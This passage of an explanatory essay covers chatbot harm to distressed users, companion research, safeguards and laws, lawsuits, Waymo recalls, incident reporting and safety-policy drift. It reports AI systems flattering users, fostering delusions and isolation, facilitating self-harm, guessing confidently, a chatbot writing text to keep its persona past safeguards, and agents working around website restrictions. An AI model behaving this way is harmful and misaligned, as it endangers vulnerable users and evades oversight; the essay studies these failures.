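A filter that judges one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation, because each message may be acceptable by itself. An assistant might agree that a coincidence is strange, then that the user notices things other people miss, and later that the user's family doesn't understand. Only the whole sequence shows that the assistant is isolating the user. Context can also change the meaning of a single request. A lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon alleges that he asked ChatGPT to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that it complied. Someone with a terminal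 illness might ask for the same thing, but according to the lawsuit, the boy had been expressing suicidal thoughts for weeks.

Small failure rates also add up over many messages. If each reply to a distressed user independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, a user who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

Long conversations can change the assistant's behaviour too, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding earlier messages from real conversations to the text that a model received. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. After allowing for the model copying bad replies from the earlier assistant, the researchers found that each additional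 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount.

Starting a new conversation doesn't always remove the problem. One of the 19 users had a chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

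### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the company's October 2025 estimates and the effects of retraining its default model, GPT-5.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Fall in unwanted replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Hard test cases passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
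| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. People in crisis would use a popular product even if it had no effect on them, so these figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI cautions that because the signs are rare, small differences in measurement can change the totals considerably. Its software also flags some people who are well, as any monitor for a rare condition does, and misses people who hide their distress.

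The improvements are probably real, but their size is uncertain. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model to produce it and graded the results. Clinicians found smaller improvements, but they used difficult cases and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The figures for real use are relative to the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a very good reply would not satisfy all of them. OpenAI's announcement also omits how common unwanted replies were in real use before the change. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference at this scale.

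### Independent tests

Researchers outside the companies have found serious failures. Moore, Anthis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking in realistic therapy conversations.

*DelusionEval* is more demanding because it uses 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who experienced delusions. The researchers gave a model each excerpt up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply. The table shows how often some of the behaviours occurred.

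| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
| Behaviour linked to delusions | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Encouraging a personal relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better when the researchers retested it. This is because they had chosen excerpts with bad replies, and a second attempt will often be better by chance. The two right-hand columns are therefore a fairer comparison, and they still show a large improvement.

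GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in only 63.2% of the relevant cases, however, and some models did far worse, such as the small Qwen3.5-9B at 5.0%. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, encouraged a personal relationship in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Moore and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, and the judging method had agreed with human judgements only about 78% of the time. The test also returns to the original conversation after each reply, so it can't show whether a better model would have made the rest of the conversation safer.

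### Companions and loneliness

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most young people who use companions evidently have human friends too.

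Loneliness could lead people to use AI companions, or companions could make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could cause both the loneliness and the companion use. Gallup's researchers warn that their survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But a trial of this size would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. The average could also hide serious harm to one or two people.

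*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that companions displace friends, but prediction alone doesn't establish cause. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) acknowledges that people have found comfort in companions, and that a companion's constant availability may help someone with depression or anxiety. The evidence seems strong enough to justify protecting vulnerable users, but too weak to show that companions make the typical user lonelier.

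### Protections and their costs

Every protection can fail to act when it should, or act when it shouldn't, and most require the company to learn more about its users.

| Protection | If it fails to act | If it acts wrongly | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating age | A child gets the adult version | An adult loses functions or has to prove their age | Analysis of every user's behaviour, and sometimes a face scan or identity document |
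| Parental controls | A child opens another account | A parent blocks help that a teenager needs | A parent learns about private use |
| Detecting distress | Someone in danger gets an ordinary reply | A novelist gets a crisis message | Software analyses intimate conversations |
| Changing the response | The assistant continues a harmful conversation | Someone who wanted to talk gets a script | Little beyond detection |
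| Referring to help | The user doesn't learn where to get help | Repeated referrals teach users to ignore them | Little, unless the company needs the user's location |
| Breaks and time limits | A harmful conversation continues for hours | The system cuts someone off in a crisis | A record of time spent |
| Alerting another person | Nobody comes | Family or police learn something private | Disclosure outside the company |

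**Estimating age.** Children can lie when a company asks for their birth date. OpenAI therefore began estimating ages in January 2026 from account information and patterns of use, and lets adults correct a mistake by verifying their age. Suppose 10 million of a service's 100 million users are under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly classes 5% of adults as minors. One million minors would get the adult version, and 4.5 million adults would get the restricted one. If all those adults verified their age, the company or its contractor would handle 4.5 million face scans or identity documents. Restricting only the most dangerous content would make these mistakes less harmful.

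**Parental controls.** Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers', set hours when the teenager can't use it, and turn off some features. Character.AI, which offers AI companions, went further and announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Parental controls work best when the parent is attentive and the home is safe. If a teenager asks about abuse by a parent, showing that parent the transcript could put the teenager in danger. Letting parents change settings but not read conversations is safer.

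**Detecting distress.** To detect harm that builds up gradually, the software has to analyze the whole conversation, and perhaps earlier ones. It could keep a running record of signs such as hopelessness, isolation and talk of a plan. This record would be extremely sensitive, so the company should delete it after a short period and not use it for advertising.

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also trains its models to acknowledge a user's fear without confirming a false belief. In its example, a user believes aircraft are inserting thoughts into their mind. The assistant replies that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests contacting a doctor or a trusted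 friend.

**Referring to help.** Even a referral to a service that is open and nearby may not be enough. In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, developers shouldn't count a referral as a success just because the user was shown it. After several referrals without effect, the assistant needs to try something else, such as helping the user write a message to someone they trust.

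**Breaks and time limits.** OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Some laws now require a reminder every three hours, which is rather late, because someone who sends one message a minute will have sent 180 by then, and *DelusionEval* found measurable changes after 100. A break also leaves the conversation unchanged, so the assistant may continue as before when the user returns. Developers could have the model start again with less of the old conversation, but it might then lose earlier signs that the user was in danger. A strict time limit needs an exception for users in crisis.

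**Alerting another person.** Axios reports that OpenAI also planned to let users add trusted contacts. This is less intrusive than calling the police, because the user chooses the contact in advance. A short alert that the user may need support also discloses less than a transcript. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a week, OpenAI would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Automatic alerts would not need these reviewers, but with even a modest error rate, many thousands of families would get false alarms every week.

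### Confident false advice

When an assistant doesn't know an answer, guessing is more dangerous than admitting it, because the user usually can't tell a guess from knowledge. This matters in companion apps too. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 67% of American adults who used AI companions had used them for health and lifestyle advice.

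Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The other rates below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). For illustration, the last two columns assume that each model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

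| Model | Rate | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 236 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 44 | 356 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 384 |

The models differ in accuracy, so the rate alone doesn't determine how many false answers users receive. A developer can also lower the rate by making a model decline more often, even when it would have been right. Still, the gap between 4% and 59% is so large that guessing must depend heavily on how developers train their models. For medical questions, a developer should probably accept more unanswered questions to get fewer wrong answers, provided the assistant tells the user where to find a reliable answer.

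### Legal duties in December 2026

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Operators must:

- disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services
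- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An increase in referrals could mean better detection, as with Anthropic's totals of banned accounts. The duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, which may discourage companies from finding out users' ages.

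New York's law on AI companions, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users have no right to sue under the law.

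The EU has no equivalent duty to detect a crisis. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Since August 2026, it has also required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. European data protection law treats health information as especially sensitive, so a company that detects distress needs a strong legal basis for processing that information.

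Some newer American laws go further. Illinois has prohibited AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025. A Washington State law passed in 2026 will require hourly reminders for minors from January 2027. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as enacted in 2025, takes effect the same month and requires operating systems to collect a user's age during device setup and give apps the user's age group. This could spare people from proving their age to every app, but it depends on someone entering the right age.

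### The court cases over deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 the San Francisco court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, including one brought by a Lebanese family over a teenager's suicide (Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

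A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove negligence. Either way, they would have to prove causation, which may be the hardest part if the person was already ill or suicidal before using the chatbot.

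In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision does not settle what happened. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used one of Character.AI's companions, so there will be no verdict in that case on the companies' responsibility.

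State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after a similar one from Florida in June. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims and used its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. Texas also sued in October over harmful advice and addictiveness to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

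### Responsibility, privacy and choice

OpenAI says that ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to talk and guide them towards help, and that its safeguards are improving. In the Raine case, it blamed misuse of the product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Better monitoring makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know about a danger, so courts and legislators will have to avoid rewarding companies for not monitoring.

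The families blame the harm on design. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the litigation, accuses the companies of deliberately putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bare refusal could leave a suicidal user alone. But an assistant can refuse to help with a plan and still keep talking, so that risk does not justify helping.

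The misuse defence is weak in safety engineering terms, whether or not it succeeds in court. Teenagers can be expected to ignore terms of service, and distressed people to ask for things that could hurt them. A designer who followed the order of measures in the machinery standard would treat both as foreseeable and would not rely on terms of service to prevent them.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to establish which users are children. Identifying children is difficult without collecting more data about all users. People may also stop confiding in an assistant if they expect it to alert someone, and those with nobody else to talk to would lose the most.

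Adults can reasonably object to protections designed for children. A novelist may want to write about suicide, a widower may enjoy talking to an AI companion every evening, and a patient may want a frank answer about a drug. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the company should treat adults like adults but put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. This seems a sensible starting point, but an adult experiencing a delusion may be no better able to judge the assistant's replies than a child. For adults, developers could make the mildest protections, such as honest disagreement and information about help, available in every conversation. They could alert only contacts the user has chosen, except when there is a clear and immediate danger to life.

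## Reporting failures and revising limits after release

Some limits turn out to be wrong after release, and some systems fail to stay within limits that are right. When something goes wrong in use, a careful developer goes through roughly these steps:

1. Record what happened, including the software version, the conditions and anything remote staff told the system.
2. Work out whether the system passed a limit or whether the limit itself was wrong.
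3. Restrict the system's use until there is a fix.
4. Fix the cause.
5. Test the fix, including on cases unlike the one that failed.
6. Widen use again, preferably in stages.

The second step determines what kind of fix will help. Suppose the written conditions for the children's medicine assistant exclude newborns. If it gives a wrong dose for a five-year-old, it has failed within its conditions, so the developers have to improve it or narrow the conditions. If it calculates a dose for a newborn, it has failed to recognise that the case is outside its conditions, and more accurate calculations would not fix that. If it correctly declines to give a dose for a newborn and the parents then guess one, the limit itself may be in the wrong place.

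Waymo's driverless taxis have an unusually full public record of these steps. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which publishes the report. The process counts as a recall even when the company, like Waymo, owns every car and fixes them all with a software update.

### Stopped school buses

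American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for these buses but drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem began with a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

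The failure happened within the written conditions, on ordinary streets, and involved a bus the car had already responded to. The feature that caused it had been harmless until Waymo changed a different part of the software.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the report listed 12 police citations and no collisions.

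The fix did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up students in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

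November's software update could not have prevented this, because the error was a person's wrong answer to the car's query, not the car's assessment of whether it was blocking the bus. In a fault tree, the two causes would sit under the same OR gate, and Waymo had removed only one of them. Waymo could reduce the other by having a second employee confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. The car would wait a little longer, but it is already stationary and in no danger.

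NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026 it opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the remedy. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

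That finding is worrying, but it does not show that the fix did nothing. The defect was widespread for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Sixty percent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. NHTSA has not published its total, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

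Waymo's own evidence is also weak. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the company says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and pursues it, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past. If the fleet met 2,000 such buses each school day, 15 school days without a violation would show, by the rule of three, a failure rate below one in 10,000.

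Waymo also skipped the third step. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a request that Waymo stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Wilson reports that Waymo declined. Its refusal was easier to defend in early December, when it had just finished installing a fix and no car had hit anyone, than in January, when violations were continuing.

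### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo restricted its cars on the same day that one of them failed to stop for a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It had detected the limit of what it could handle but did not move to a safe state. Hawkins's guidance treats these as two separate abilities for a developer to demonstrate.

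The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather-related controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report in May, so NHTSA required it to submit an amended report describing one.

Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is often the fastest fix, since a company can do it before it understands why the system failed. But the restriction is based on a proxy for the danger, so it can miss some cases. For example, keeping cars off fast roads in heavy rain doesn't protect them from flooding caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

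Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

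The report gives two causes. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, which is a failure to detect the edge of the permitted area. A car could also enter one because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Better detection of cones would help mainly with the first cause, so the June software addressed both. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

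According to NHTSA's record, Waymo reported this recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June. It began installing the fix on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, with eight more incidents involving closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A software update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

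California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state also cited a car that had tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police slow traffic by weaving across the lanes. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, staying off freeways in the interim. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for people directing traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with a software update.

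The June report lists 13 events over 38 days, and the autumn total was 11 over 40 days. The periods may not be comparable, because Waymo's freeway mileage probably changed and the June report mentions other events that it does not describe. Still, the similar totals suggest that the June fix did not solve the problem. Waymo returned to freeways nine days after the first cars received the fix. It may have tested the software thoroughly in simulation beforehand, but nine days left little time to test it on the full variety of real roadworks. Waymo could have reopened a few freeways first, and the rest only after its cars had encountered thousands of closures there without entering one.

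Writing "no closed lanes" in an ODD is much easier than building a car that always recognises one. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a police officer at a roadblock is making up a temporary rule, and that human drivers follow it because they understand what the officer wants. No list of signs and cones will cover every such case. For now, a car that sees something unusual ahead probably needs a general rule to slow down and stay behind the traffic in front.

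Rivers reports that Waymo recorded no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall. Such incidents can occur despite Waymo's low overall crash rate, because a car may drive millions of miles for each construction zone it enters by mistake. But an average over all those miles reveals little about the risk to road workers who rely on cones to keep traffic out.

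### What companies have to report

The school bus cases exposed a gap in the federal reporting rules. Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but no crash report is required when a car passes a stopped school bus without crashing. NHTSA opened its first investigation into these cases in October 2025 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

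The table compares this order, as NHTSA amended it in 2025, with duties under the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

| | US crash reporting order | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
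| Trigger | A crash within 30 seconds of the automated system being in use | Death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk |
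| Deadline | Five days for the most serious crashes, including any that kill someone or involve a pedestrian; monthly for lesser ones above a damage threshold | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | NHTSA | The national market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services |

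Companies report crashes quickly under the American order. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

A company also has to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that there is one, even if no one has crashed. This rule can cover failures like the school bus violations, but the five days start only when the company itself decides that there is a defect. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix for those violations and decided on a recall more than a month later.

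Article 73 covers more kinds of harm, but it doesn't cover every AI system that might cause them. The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, and providers of AI medical devices mostly report injuries under the rules for medical devices. A general chat assistant is not usually high-risk, so the deaths that families have linked to ChatGPT would probably not have to be reported under Article 73 either. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 73 will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

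The deadlines under Article 73 also depend on a link between the AI system and the harm. A provider has to report once it has established that link or finds one reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The link may be clear within hours in the case of a wrong dose, but if a user became isolated over months of conversation, it may be the main question in a lawsuit years later.

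SB 53 has the highest threshold for reporting. According to Anterola and colleagues, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. One user's death would not normally meet that definition. The requirement to report deception is more useful as an early warning, because it can apply before anyone is hurt. But the developer will be the first to judge whether the behaviour clearly raised catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the agents that worked around website restrictions in 2026 had minimal effects, so SB 53 probably doesn't require developers to report cases like those.

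All three rules depend, to varying degrees, on harm having already happened. Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes that hurt nobody, with some protection from penalties. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they reveal a weakness sooner. A similar system for AI might collect cases in which a guard blocked a dangerous action at the last moment, or in which remote staff gave a car a wrong answer that did no harm.

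### Changing a system without losing its approval

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update. American vehicle law does not require companies to get federal approval before changing their software. California does approve the conditions in which driverless cars may operate, known as the operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025. But an update can change the cars' behaviour considerably without changing the approved ODD.

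The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, deals with this through *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again.

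The plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change in enough detail to check whether an update matches it. The second sets out how the manufacturer will make and test the changes, including which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of the changes together. If an update fails its tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

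If the medicine assistant were an approved medical device, its plan might work like this:

| Proposed change | Covered? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to recognise more misspelled medicine names | Yes | Runs the agreed tests and releases the update if it passes |
| Read photographs from a new type of phone camera | Yes, if the plan lists it | Tests the assistant on photographs from that camera |
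| Suggest a medicine for a child's symptoms | No, because this is a new use | Applies for a new authorisation |
| Allow more wrong doses in the tests | No, because this changes the plan | Asks the FDA to authorise a new plan |

Developers need to compare each update with the version the FDA reviewed as well as with the previous update. If each update is allowed to make up to 5% more errors than the one before, the tenth could make 63% more errors than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and still pass every test. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. To prevent errors from building up in a similar way from one company's device to the next, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under a plan.

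The tests also have to cover more than the part that changed. If Waymo had been working under such a plan, the August update might have counted as an improvement in how cars predict other road users, and a test of predictions alone could have shown that improvement. The danger appeared only when the car used those predictions to decide whether it was blocking a bus. Waymo would have to test every release on encounters with school buses and the other hazards it has identified, even if nobody meant to change how the car handles them.

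The approach works only in part for products built on general-purpose models. The online shop can limit its agent to a model version it has tested, and write down which tests a new version must pass. But the model's developer decides when to withdraw the old version, and the new one may have abilities that the plan doesn't cover. If it does, the shop should probably treat it as a new system and test it from the beginning.

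Wilson reports that Waymo thinks recall procedures do not suit software that improves continuously. This objection has some merit, since the school bus fix was on every affected car before the company filed its report. But the later incidents are a reason to keep the procedure. In a recall, the company identifies a defect and gives a date by which it says it had fixed it, and this allowed NHTSA to count the incidents that came after.

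### How limits erode

An organisation can also move away from its limits without anyone deciding to. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving around within three boundaries. If they cross the first, the organisation loses too much money, if they cross the second, they have more work than they can manage, and if they cross the third, there may be an accident.

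Managers push work away from the financial boundary by asking people to do more with fewer resources, while workers avoid exhaustion by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary. People feel a tight budget or a long shift every day, but they usually can't tell how close they are to an accident. Each shortcut makes sense to the person who takes it, and when nothing goes wrong it becomes the normal way to work.

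One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made decisions under their own pressures, and none could easily see how those decisions combined.

Layers of protection can make drift harder to notice. If the shop's employee stops reading address changes before approving them, the payment rules still stop most thefts, so nothing seems to have changed. Suppose the chance of a major theft rises from 1% to 5% a year (these numbers are invented). The shop still has a 95% chance of avoiding one next year, and its managers may conclude that the careful checks were unnecessary.

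Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would be enough, because the same pressures tend to use them up. Campaigns urging people to be careful work only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise recognising it. The shop could plant a few false address changes each week and count how many its employee approves, so that managers would notice if checks were becoming less careful before a thief took advantage.

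Waymo will probably face similar pressures as it grows. Claims Journal cites reports that it plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars. At the autumn's rate of closed-lane incidents per car, a fleet that size would have about 49 incidents in 40 days, up from 11. Each restriction would also affect more passengers and cost more revenue, giving the company more reason to lift it early.

Rasmussen's account has a weakness as a theory because, after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find earlier compromises and call them drift, including ones that organisations without accidents also made. The account is more useful when applied to a change whose consequences are still unknown.

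### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the dangers listed in its safety policy. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 2.2 had listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote in that version that this ability could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the threshold or the safeguards. Anthropic kept testing its models' cyber abilities, but no result would oblige it to add safeguards.

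Anthropic justified the February rewrite as a whole partly by arguing that a careful developer gains little by stopping alone. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest security measures Anthropic had once planned. Of these reasons, the difficulty of testing bears most directly on cyberattacks, since Anthropic had never managed to say where the threshold for them should be.

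This partly fits Rasmussen's account, since Anthropic was under competitive pressure and the change reduced its obligations. Other companies have made similar changes. For example, xAI removed its two numerical criteria in June.

But this change is more fairly called a deliberate loosening under pressure than drift. Drift in Rasmussen's sense is gradual, and the people involved hardly notice it. Anthropic made this change in one step, in a numbered public document that anyone could compare with the previous version. It also gave up less than the word "dropped" suggests, because a category with no threshold could not have triggered anything.

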